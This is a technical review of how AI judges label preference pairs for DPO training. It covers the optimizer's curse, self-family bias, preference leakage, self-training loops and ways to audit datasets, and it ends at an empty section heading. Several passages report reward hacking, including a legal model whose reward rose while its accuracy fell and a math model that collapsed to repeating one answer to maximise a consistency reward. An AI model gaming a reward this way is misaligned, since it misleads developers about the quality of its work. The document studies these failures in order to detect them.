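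When all ten candidates are nearly equal, no order of comparing and scoring works well. The scores tie, and the comparison results change with the order in which the candidates are presented. Kim and colleagues also saw this more often in closely ranked pairs. Running all 45 comparisons might still reveal a small difference, but dropping the prompt takes no extra work and avoids training on a pair that could make the generator worse.

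The choice of method depends as much on the judge's strengths as on cost. Comparing first can exclude the top-scoring candidate, so it makes sense when the judge compares better than it scores, as the reward models for driving videos did. Tone can sway comparisons of written answers, so for these it is safer to select the pair by score and use comparisons only to break ties or check the result.

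## What happens to the dataset when the judge is wrong?

All of these designs use the judge's verdicts to pick the best and worst candidates. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so choosing the extremes selects for the judge's errors as well as real differences in quality, even if the judge is unbiased.

### Why the top candidate is usually overrated

Suppose that each score is the output's true quality plus an error:

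score = quality + error

Assume that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The top score among ten candidates can then be worked out in three steps:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414.
2. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. The top score therefore averages 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18.
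3. Quality and error have the same distribution, and the selection depends only on their sum, so each contributes half of the 2.18, or 1.09.

With ten candidates, the error in a random candidate's score averages 0, but the error in the top candidate's score averages 1.09. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The error grows with the number of candidates, and the top-scoring of 100 has an average score of 3.55, of which 1.77 is error. The judge has also usually underrated the rejected output, which has the lowest score. With ten candidates, the average score margin between the chosen and rejected outputs is 4.35, but the true difference in quality averages only half that.

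The pair is still usually in the right order. Under these assumptions, the judge's scores would put 25 per cent of random pairs in the wrong order, but only about 3 per cent of pairs made from the best and worst of ten. Errors that are unrelated from one candidate to the next mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. It is more dangerous if the judge always overrates the same feature, because the chosen outputs will then tend to have more of it than the rejected ones, and DPO will train the generator to produce it.

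### Errors that both stages share

A judge's error can be split into a part that affects only one judgment and a part that affects its scores and comparisons alike:

score of A = quality of A + shared error of A + scoring error

The comparison of A with B depends on this difference:

(quality of A + shared error of A) − (quality of B + shared error of B) + comparison error

The shared error is in both formulas, so only the scoring and comparison errors can make a comparison contradict the scores. If the judge made only shared errors, its comparisons would always agree with its scores, and UnifiedReward's first stage would never change the final pair.

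Suppose a judge adds two points for saturated colours. Image A has muted colours and a true quality of 7, and image B has saturated colours and a true quality of 6. The judge scores A at 7 and B at 8, and also prefers B when it compares them. The two verdicts agree because they share the same error, so their agreement doesn't confirm that B is better. A judge that favours long answers would make the same mistake with text.

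The next table shows the most that extra judgments could achieve in the ten-candidate example if the developer repeated them until the separate errors averaged out completely.

| Part of the error variance that is shared | True quality of the top candidate | Error remaining in its score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 0 |
| Half | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| All | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With a single score per candidate, quality and error are both 1.09 in every row. Two-stage filtering does not reach the figures in the first two rows because it adds only one comparison per candidate.

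The style bias that Tripathi and colleagues found affected comparisons much more than scores, so a conflict between the two could expose it. A preference for length may be harder to detect. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on real programmers' choices between two outputs. In coding chats, the judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while the programmers favoured shorter ones.

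### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also favour text from models related to it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) measured this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family supplied a judge and answers to 194 prompts, and no judge evaluated its own answers. The judges compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

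Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0 per cent of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent under the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers also gained 7.6 points from their own family's judge, while Llama's gained 3.4 and Gemma's 8.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have mixed bias with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so even an unbiased judge would have produced a difference like the one this measure gives, which is a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge.

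Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, the judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61 per cent, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. Accounting for human verdicts on the answers' quality didn't reduce the preference.

Judges do not always favour models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that win rates rose by 3.80 per cent for Gemma and 2.63 per cent for Llama when the judge was from the same family, but the Qwen judge rated its own family 2.78 per cent lower than the other judges did.

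In two-stage filtering, all ten candidates come from one generator, so a fixed bonus for the generator's family would raise every score equally and cancel out. But some candidates may still be more predictable to the judge than others. If the judge favours predictable text, it will tend to choose the candidates most like its own writing, and DPO will move the generator towards that style.

### Preference leakage

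A generator that has learned the judge's style may get higher scores from that judge than it deserves. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name and defines it as a judge inflating a trained model's evaluation because the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the "student", on each model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score is calculated for two judges and their students. It measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gave that student 40 per cent, the average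 would be 50 per cent and the excess would be 10 points, or 20 per cent of the average. The final score averages this percentage over the two students.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent. For GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1 per cent, so leakage depends heavily on which models are involved. Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to test how closely the data source and the judge must be related:

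| Relation between the data source and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from training on complete answers. Li and colleagues also tested DPO, in a set-up closer to two-stage filtering. The model being trained wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one. Leakage fell to 5.2 per cent, probably because the judge influenced which answer was chosen but not how it was worded. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten candidates could produce more leakage, because it selects more strongly for whatever the judge scores highly.

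Reading the answers may not reveal the problem. The judges did about as well as chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart with 82.4 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the answers carried recognisable traces of their source. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, a model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. This reduced leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

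Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) guarded against the most direct form of this bias in *COIG-P* by never letting a model score its own response. They built the Chinese dataset of about a million preference pairs by having 15 models answer each of 92,784 questions. For each question, they picked a scorer at random from eight of those models, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points.

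Rotating the scorers prevents any single model's preferences from determining the whole dataset, but it doesn't remove errors that all eight share. The rule against a model scoring its own responses still lets related models score each other, so GPT-4o could score GPT-4's answers. When one model generates all the candidates, avoiding self-scoring means using a different model as the judge.

### Why the same judge can't reveal the damage

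If a developer tests the trained generator with the judge that built the dataset, the measured improvement includes shared error as well as real improvement. Suppose all the error in the ten-candidate example is shared, and the generator learns to produce outputs like the top candidate every time. The original judge would measure an improvement of 2.18, although true quality rose by only 1.09. A judge with unrelated errors would measure 1.09. A judge whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the original judge's would measure about 1.63, so half of the exaggeration would remain.

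In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they ran in 2024 with an iterative form of DPO. In each round, the generator wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored them alongside an answer of its own. Pairs whose scores differed by enough went into the dataset. After training, GPT-4o also judged the generator, in some tests against GPT-4o's own answers.

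After three rounds, the win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent for a Llama generator and from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent for a Mistral one. Tsai and colleagues warn that part of this gain may come from the generators becoming more like GPT-4o rather than better. The Mistral generator's average answer also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Longer answers can be more informative, but the scoring did not control for length, and the developers did not check whether the final test's length correction works for answers that long.

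They also repeated the training with open models instead of GPT-4o as the labelling judge. The gain was 8.4 points instead of 13.6 with Llama 3.1 70B, and 9.5 instead of 11.7 with Mistral Large. Some of the difference could be GPT-4o favouring generators it had helped to train, but GPT-4o may also have given better labels. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because GPT-4o judged every final test. Each configuration was also trained only once.

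UnifiedReward's ablation used three other reward models as scorers, which avoided the most direct form of this problem, but those models could share some of UnifiedReward's errors.

### When more optimization makes outputs worse

In the model with normally distributed errors, choosing from more candidates always improves true quality, which rises from 1.09 with ten candidates to 1.77 with 100, even as the error grows. Real reward models can behave worse. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models to imitate a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, and then optimized outputs against the imitations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the gold score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

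Whether the dataset's quality falls depends on where the judge makes errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a judge that adds the same amount to every score is inaccurate but still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Errors do harm when they are large and occur on rare, bad outputs.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a judge that is wrong about a rare output. A generator produces a good output (quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The bad output has a feature that the judge overrates. The judge scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so it ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the bad one the highest score.

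The average results of best-of-N selection follow from these numbers:

| Candidates (N) | Bad output chosen | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising as the number of candidates increases, but quality peaks at about four. With ten candidates, quality is still better than without selection, but nearly a fifth of the chosen outputs are bad. In almost all of those cases, the rejected output is mediocre and therefore better than the chosen one. The developer would see only that the scores had improved.

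In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of training data changes this. They treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they selected from up to 8,192 responses. The best improvement they could achieve, as measured by the large model, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either formula, each further improvement of the same size requires far more data than the last.

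Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. K measures how far selection moves the outputs from the generator's usual distribution. For best-of-N, K is log N − (N−1)/N. With ten candidates, K is 1.40, which limits the improvement to 1.67 standard deviations. If p is 1, 600 comparisons give a limit of 3.77 and 300,000 give a limit of 5.16. The limit from using ten candidates is therefore tighter, and more comparisons don't raise it, though they can still make the reward model more accurate.

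Training can amplify the judge's errors more than selection does, because the generator learns to produce features that were rare among its original outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization also occurs with methods like DPO, sometimes before training completes one pass through the data.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case from reinforcement learning, where the model can keep adapting to the reward as it trains. A legal reasoning model's training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A judge that gave higher scores for those features would not have detected the decline.

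### Auditing the dataset

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the final pairs without knowing which output the judge chose. If they agree with the dataset on 90 per cent of 400 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.029

A sample of 400 pairs gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. In a dataset of 14,000 pairs, people would then disagree with roughly 1,000 to 1,800 of the judge's labels. The margin depends mainly on the size of the sample, so the same 400 pairs would give nearly the same precision for a dataset of a million.

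For COIG-P, three postgraduate students checked whether the outputs in 240 pairs were in the right order and whether the chosen output was accurate. They approved 90.83 per cent of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The sample included only 40 pairs from each of six subjects, so the 85 per cent result for mathematics has a margin of about 11 points. Comparing subjects requires a larger sample.

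People also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had two annotators label 400 pairs, and the two agreed on only 66.5 per cent. When outputs are closely matched, 90 per cent agreement with the dataset may therefore be unattainable. Having two people label each pair shows how much disagreement to expect even if the judge makes no errors.

The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish random mistakes from a consistent bias. Suppose people reject the dataset's label in 40 of the 400 pairs. If they prefer the shorter answer in about half of those 40, length probably isn't the cause. If they prefer it in 38, the judge almost certainly overrates length, and DPO will pass that preference on to the generator.

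A judge from another model family can check many more pairs than people can, and the developer can send the disagreements to human annotators. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on questions with misleading cues, such as a false appeal to authority or a hint about what the user wanted to hear. A second judge from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to these cues. A judge from a different family can do better, but the best choice depends on the bias. Judges from different families could still agree on a wrong label if, for example, both prefer longer answers.

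Software can test for biases like that by comparing the surface features of chosen and rejected outputs. For text, these include length, headings and lists; for images, saturation, brightness and sharpness. If the chosen answer is longer in 75 per cent of pairs, length may have influenced the judge, but better answers may also need more words. If people in the human sample prefer the longer answer in only 55 per cent of the same pairs, the difference suggests that the judge is biased towards length.

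Mittal and colleagues use a more systematic version of this comparison. A language model notes which output in each pair does better on each of several criteria, such as clarity or error handling. The researchers then fit one statistical model to people's choices and another to the judge's. If a criterion has a larger weight in the second model, it affects the judge's choices more than people's. The method can find biases that nobody thought to measure, although mistakes by the language model that compares the outputs can affect the results.

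*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether assistants know when to apply a user's remembered preference. Each item has two situations, only one of which calls for applying the preference, and the same four possible replies for both. The correct reply should depend on the context, so Lu and colleagues checked whether a model could guess it from the replies alone. They gave a Qwen model the request and the four replies, without the preference or either situation, and ran this three times. They removed the item if Qwen picked the reply that follows the preference in at least two of the three runs.

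A developer could hide the prompt and have the judge pick the better output in each pair. With the caption "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" hidden, the judge can't check which image matches it. If it still picks the dataset's chosen image in most pairs, the labels may depend more on general attractiveness than on the caption. That isn't necessarily an error, since a blurred or distorted image is worse for almost any prompt.

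The rule for removing items would need to change, though. A model that guesses among four replies picks a particular one at least twice in three tries only 16 per cent of the time. With two outputs, that rises to 50 per cent, so the rule would remove half of the pairs even if the judge were guessing. A better approach is to measure how often the judge picks the chosen output across the whole dataset, with the two outputs in random order, and then have people check the pairs where hiding the prompt made no difference.

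## What goes wrong when a reward model labels data for its own training?

A generator trained on preference data learns the errors in the data's labels. In self-training, developers also train the reward model on labels it assigned. This reinforces the reward model's mistakes, which it can then repeat when it labels the next dataset. Researchers call these labels pseudo-labels because a model assigned them but training treats them as correct.

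How far an error can spread depends on which model learns from the labels:

- The judge labels data for a generator and doesn't learn from it. A wrong label can harm the generator, but the judge stays the same.
- The judge labels data for its own next version, so an error can grow from one version to the next.
- One model generates the outputs and also judges them. Training then changes the outputs and the standard for judging them at the same time.

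UnifiedReward only labels data for generators. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained it before using it to build the DPO datasets, so its mistakes could not build up over several versions. However, it had already seen many of the prompts in those datasets, and some of its own training labels came from other models.

### Where UnifiedReward's training labels came from

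UnifiedReward had also trained on DPO prompts other than the questions about videos. For video generation, the overlap may be almost complete. The developers trained UnifiedReward on the 10,000 pairs of videos in the VideoDPO dataset, then took the captions for their own 10,000 pairs from the same dataset.

In the experiment on questions about images, the judge and the generator both started as LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They then became separate models, but they could still share the same weaknesses. For example, if the original model tends to misread small signs in photographs, the generator may give a wrong answer and the judge may accept it.

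Wang, Zang and colleagues call the judge's training data a "human preference dataset", but people supplied only about half of the labels that have a stated source in this table or none at all:

| Dataset | Samples used | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| VideoFeedback | 36,600 | People |
| EvalMuse | 35,700 | People, at least three per image |
| HPD | 25,600 | People's votes |
| LiFT-HRA | 20,000 | People |
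| ShareGPTVideo | 51,000 | Apparently a language model |
| VideoDPO | 10,000 | An automatic scoring system |
| LLaVA-Critic | 50,000 | Not stated |
| Open-Image-Preferences | 7,400 | Not stated |

The entry for ShareGPTVideo is based on the title of the paper that introduced its preference data, which describes the training signal as "language model reward". If that reading is right, people labelled about 118,000 of the 236,000 samples and automatic systems labelled about 61,000. LLaVA-Critic makes up about a fifth of the total because the developers used only 50,000 of its 113,000 samples.

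The source of the labels affects whether the comparisons and scores used in two-stage filtering have the same errors. UnifiedReward learned to compare answers from ShareGPTVideo's pairs and to score them from the individual scores in the same dataset. If the original labeller overrated long answers, UnifiedReward could have learned that mistake for both stages. For video generation, the comparison labels came from VideoDPO's automatic system and the scores came from people. Some of the errors in these two sets should be unrelated, so the comparisons have a better chance of exposing a bad score.

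### West-of-N: comparisons that train a scorer

The founding experiment on text lets a reward model label data for its successor. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, named the method after "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". It has five steps:

1. Train a teacher on half of a human preference dataset. The teacher compares two answers and doesn't give scores.
2. Take the prompts from the other half, without the human labels, and sample 64 answers to each from the generator.
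3. Find the best and worst answers with a knockout tournament, which takes 94 comparisons instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair.
4. Optionally, drop pairs in which the teacher has little confidence or the generator was unlikely to write the answers.
5. Train a student, which scores one answer at a time, on equal numbers of human pairs and new pairs.

The teacher compares answers because models that do this can be more accurate than scoring models trained on the same data. The student has to give scores because the reinforcement learning that follows requires a number for each answer.

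The main tests used Reddit posts with summaries, and conversations in which people had rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The teacher, student and generator were all versions of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. West-of-N raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point from doubling the human data.

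A comparison on the Reddit data shows how much the choice of pairs matters. For the last column, each reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model trained on human preferences compares that pick with a single ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of the picked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random answers, labelled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
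| Plus the best answer with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best answer with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Naive self-training, in which the model labels two random answers, made results slightly worse. Random pairs are often close in quality, which makes them easy to mislabel. Pairing the answers the model ranks best and worst out of 64 reduces this problem. Pace and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4 and found that they became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, with no decline up to 64.

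The teacher's accuracy on the Reddit data was also 72.5 per cent, so the student only matched its teacher by this measure. Much of the gain could come from transferring a pairwise model's skill to a scoring model, rather than from learning anything new about people's preferences. Gains were smaller when the first model was less accurate.

Dropping the pairs with the least confident labels further raised both accuracy and the quality of the picked summaries. Dropping the answers that the generator was least likely to write had a smaller effect on accuracy, but the picked summaries were better.

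### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues also prove a limit on labelling errors. Suppose that for every possible pair of answers, the teacher's probability that one beats the other is within ε of the true probability. As the number of candidates grows without limit, the selected pair then satisfies:

P(best beats worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that the generator can produce some pair with a certain winner, so the true probability for that pair is 1. The teacher gives it at least 1 − ε.
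2. The method selects the pair to which the teacher gives the highest probability, which is therefore also at least 1 − ε.
3. The true probability for the selected pair can be at most ε lower, which gives 1 − 2ε.

With an ε of 0.1, at least 80 per cent of the labels would be correct. But ε is the teacher's largest error on any pair, which can be high even when its average error is low. Suppose that 1 per cent of a generator's answers contain an invented quotation. The teacher gives such an answer a 99 per cent chance of beating any ordinary one, although the true chance is 10 per cent, and it makes no other errors. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs contain one ordinary answer and one with an invented quotation, so the average error is under 0.02. But the largest error is 0.89, which makes 1 − 2ε negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the labels are correct.

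Selection makes this worse because it picks the pairs with the highest probability. With 64 candidates, 47 per cent of prompts would have at least one answer containing an invented quotation. If no ordinary pair reaches 99 per cent, the method would choose that answer every time it appeared alongside an ordinary one. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and an accuracy test on random pairs would hardly reveal it.

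The theorem also makes the strong assumption that some answer is certain to beat another. If people disagree so much that no answer beats another more than 80 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.8 − 2ε, or 60 per cent in the example with an ε of 0.1. A tournament among 64 candidates also only approximates the search over an unlimited number. The measured gains are therefore better evidence for West-of-N than the theorem is.

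### How a wrong label becomes more confident

Suppose a reward model assigns a 60 per cent probability that the longer of two answers is better, while people prefer the shorter one. The labelling rule turns that probability into a definite label, "longer wins". After training on that label, the next version assigns a higher probability that the longer answer is better, so it gives the pair the same label again.

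The Bradley-Terry loss shows how fast this can happen. If the judge's confidence in the labelled winner is p, one training step widens the score difference in proportion to 1 − p. The next table assumes a step size of 1 and one step per round. In the last column, each round also includes one human label that favours the shorter answer.

| Round | Confidence, pseudo-label only | Confidence, with a human label |
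|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |

The two answers have not changed in the middle column. The confidence rises only because the rule discards the judge's uncertainty. If the training target were the judge's own 60 per cent instead of a definite winner, the loss for this pair would already be at its minimum, and training on it would not change the judge.

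With equal numbers of human labels and pseudo-labels, the model's preference for the wrong response falls towards 50 per cent. A larger share of human labels would push it below 50 per cent, and the pseudo-labels would then be correct too. A confidence filter set at 75 per cent would also reject this pair at the start, but it would accept a wrong label that started at 80 per cent confidence.

Real training spreads the mistake further, because a judge that learns from one pair to prefer longer answers applies that preference to similar pairs. If the generator also trains on the labels, it writes longer answers, and the next dataset contains more of them. In two-stage filtering, the judge's comparisons and scores would probably agree more often, since the same final pairs are used to train both. The first stage would then reject fewer candidates, even if the judge had become less accurate.

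### When the generator is its own judge

The clearest case of collapse comes from mathematics rather than preference data. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning without using the correct answers. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the pseudo-label. Solutions that reached this answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

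This worked well at first. Accuracy on three held-out competition tests roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the three training sets, accuracy peaked about as high as it did when the model trained on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the correct answers kept improving the model past that point. Accuracy also collapsed with MATH, one of the other two sets, when training went beyond two passes through the data.

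The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. The reward measures agreement, and repeating one answer is the easiest way to agree. If all 32 solutions end with "1", they all match the majority and earn the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. The reward can't show when to stop because it is highest after the collapse.

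These results concern reasoning models, not preference filters. Their reinforcement learning produced new labels at every step, whereas DPO on a finished dataset uses fixed labels. In UnifiedReward, the judge used to build each dataset was also separate from the generator. The closest equivalent in preference filtering would be a loop in which one model writes the candidates, compares and scores them, trains on the result and starts again. A judge in that loop could reach perfect agreement by always preferring whichever answer came first.

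### Fresh human labels

The most direct protection is to keep human-labeled data in the training set. Pace and colleagues ran West-of-N for several rounds, using each student as the next teacher, and kept half of the training data human-labeled throughout. The reward model got better at picking the best of the generator's current answers, but its accuracy gains on held-out human preferences shrank.

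They attribute this to the test data, in which the human preferences compare answers that the current generator would rarely write. A reward model can therefore get better at judging the generator's current answers without scoring higher on the test. That is plausible, but the reward model would also lose accuracy on the human test if its judgments had moved away from people's preferences. Asking people to compare the current generator's answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Meta collected new human labels this way while developing Llama 2.

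Old human labels can't reveal the judge's errors on kinds of output they don't cover. Finding those errors requires fresh labels on a large enough sample. If a flaw appears in 1 per cent of pairs, a sample of 400 will contain about four examples, which is too few to measure how the judge treats it.

### A frozen labeller and agreement across rounds

Developers can also keep the labels from changing too quickly. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a judge that compares two answers and writes a critique before its verdict. Each time a pair comes up in training, the judge compares it eight times, with a verdict of −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The pseudo-label combines these verdicts with the labels from earlier rounds:

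label = sign(average of the eight current verdicts + average of the earlier labels)

If the sum is 0, the pair earns no reward in that round. Otherwise, verdicts that match the label receive a reward, and those that contradict it receive a penalty. Matching verdicts also get a small bonus if their critiques resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

The formula makes labels hard to change. Suppose the first label is wrongly +1. In the next round, seven of the eight verdicts favour the correct answer, for an average of −0.75. The earlier label adds 1, so the sum is 0.25 and the wrong label stays. Even eight correct verdicts would only bring the sum to 0. The label could become correct in the round after that. Correct labels are equally hard to change, so the method works best if the judge is mostly right to begin with.

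Liang and colleagues removed each half of the formula in turn. Without the current verdicts, the label is the average of earlier labels, which always equals the initial model's label. If they changed nothing else, this was in effect a test of a frozen labeller, although they don't describe it as one. The table gives the average results of Qwen3-8B on five tests of judging:

| Source of the labels | Average result |
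|---|---|
| No further training | 70.9 |
| Current verdicts only | 70.4 |
| Initial labels only | 72.3 |
| Current verdicts and earlier labels | 73.5 |
| Human labels, without the critique bonus | 72.5 |

The frozen labels improved results, but labels from the current model alone did not. Combining the two worked best and beat human labels, but only with the critique bonus. Without the bonus, the combined method averaged 72.2, about the same as human labels. A separate test of majority voting, also without the bonus, averaged 71.7, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

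The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25 per cent at the start of training to 91.50 per cent after 320 steps. Removing the wrong labels and retraining changed the average only from 73.5 to 73.3, so the remaining errors did little measurable harm in this experiment.

ConsistRM also reduced position bias. On two of the tests, Qwen3-4B, a smaller judge, was right in both answer orders 59.9 per cent of the time before training, 61.3 per cent after training on human labels and 65.2 per cent after training with ConsistRM.

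Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training data, although they present the method as free of human labels. They removed every pair for which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Without those labels, a developer could find the pairs with unanimous verdicts but couldn't tell which verdicts were right.

Agreement can't expose that kind of error either, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer will agree with itself in every round, and freezing its labels will preserve the mistake. The researchers also tried replacing the bonus for similar critiques with one based on token-level confidence, calculated from the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens it writes. The average on two tests fell from 68.2 to about 65.5, which they attribute to training that favoured confident but wrong tokens.

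A frozen labeller also can't adapt as the generator changes, so it may have to label outputs unlike any it was trained on.

### Written reasons and unlabelled data

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a judge to write out its reasons, called a rationale, before giving a verdict. They began by training a second model, which they call a preference-proving model, to take two answers and a label and write an argument for why the label is right. They trained it on 40,500 examples with written human feedback, then used it to add rationales to a million labelled pairs, which were the first data they trained the judge on.

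Three rounds of self-training followed. In each, the judge labelled 750,000 new pairs and the preference-proving model wrote the rationales. The researchers then kept the 500,000 pairs with the most confident labels and retrained the judge on everything collected so far. Finally, they trained it once more on the human feedback.

The judge, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, reached 85.7 per cent accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and differences in style. An ordinary generative judge trained on the same million labelled pairs reached 79.2 per cent, though the final human feedback may account for part of the difference. Self-training without the rationales gave 80.4 per cent, so most of the gain seems to depend on the rationales. When the judge wrote its own rationales instead of taking them from the preference-proving model, accuracy was 84.1 per cent.

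Keeping 700,000 pseudo-labeled pairs per round gave worse results than keeping 500,000, probably because the additional labels were less reliable. Keeping 300,000 was also worse than keeping 500,000.

The new judge was also harder to exploit. During reinforcement learning with the ordinary judges, the rewards they gave kept rising while the score from a separate reference model began to fall. With the new judge, the reference score kept improving. The generator trained with the new judge won 13.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for answer length, against 10.2 per cent for the one trained with the ordinary generative judge.

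The preference-proving model always generates a justification for the label it receives. If the judge wrongly labels the longer answer as better, the justification may cite that answer's detail and thoroughness, and the next version of the judge will learn both the mistake and the reason given for it.

The selection of rationales doesn't check for this. For each pair in the labelled data, the preference-proving model writes four rationales, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score:

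score = −log P(rationale given the pair and label) / log P(rationale alone)

Suppose a generic rationale and a specific one both have a log-probability of −100 given the pair and label. Without that context, the generic one has a log-probability of −110 and the specific one −200. Their scores are −0.91 and −0.50, so the researchers keep the specific one. This removes stock phrases that would fit any pair, but a specific rationale can still support the wrong answer.

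The same 2.5 million examples also trained a smaller judge based on Llama-3.2-3B, which produced none of the pseudo-labels. Its accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for an ordinary generative judge of the same size. Labels from a separate, stronger model can therefore work well, though the smaller judge also inherits that model's mistakes.

### Several judges

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one judge removes random variation but leaves the judge's consistent errors in place, so it is not equivalent to asking several judges. When Wang, Mu and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 verdicts from their 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RM-Bench rose only from 85.7 to 86.1 per cent.

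Different judges can correct each other if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong on 10.4 per cent. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, 1.5 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong.

Now suppose that half of each judge's errors are shared, so that all three are wrong together on the same 10 per cent of pairs. The majority is then wrong on 13.1 per cent. Requiring all three to agree doesn't help, because it discards many correct labels but keeps every shared error, which leaves 13.8 per cent of the remaining labels wrong. None of the self-training experiments described here tested a panel of different judges, so its effect on real self-training is unknown.

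A second judge also has to be good at the task. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained SDXL on pairs labelled by GPT-4o and, separately, on pairs labelled by UnifiedReward. PickScore rose from 57.82 to 59.12 with GPT-4o's labels and to 68.28 with UnifiedReward's. If those scores reflect real quality, giving GPT-4o's judgments the same weight as UnifiedReward's could make the image labels worse.

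## Which selection rules produce more useful preference pairs?

A correctly labeled pair can still improve the generator very little. Even with a perfect judge, a developer has to choose which two of the ten scored candidates to pair and whether to keep the prompt. UnifiedReward pairs the highest-scoring winner with the lowest-scoring loser for every prompt. The main experiments on other rules all train text generators, so their results may not apply to images and video.

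### The number of candidates and the rejected output

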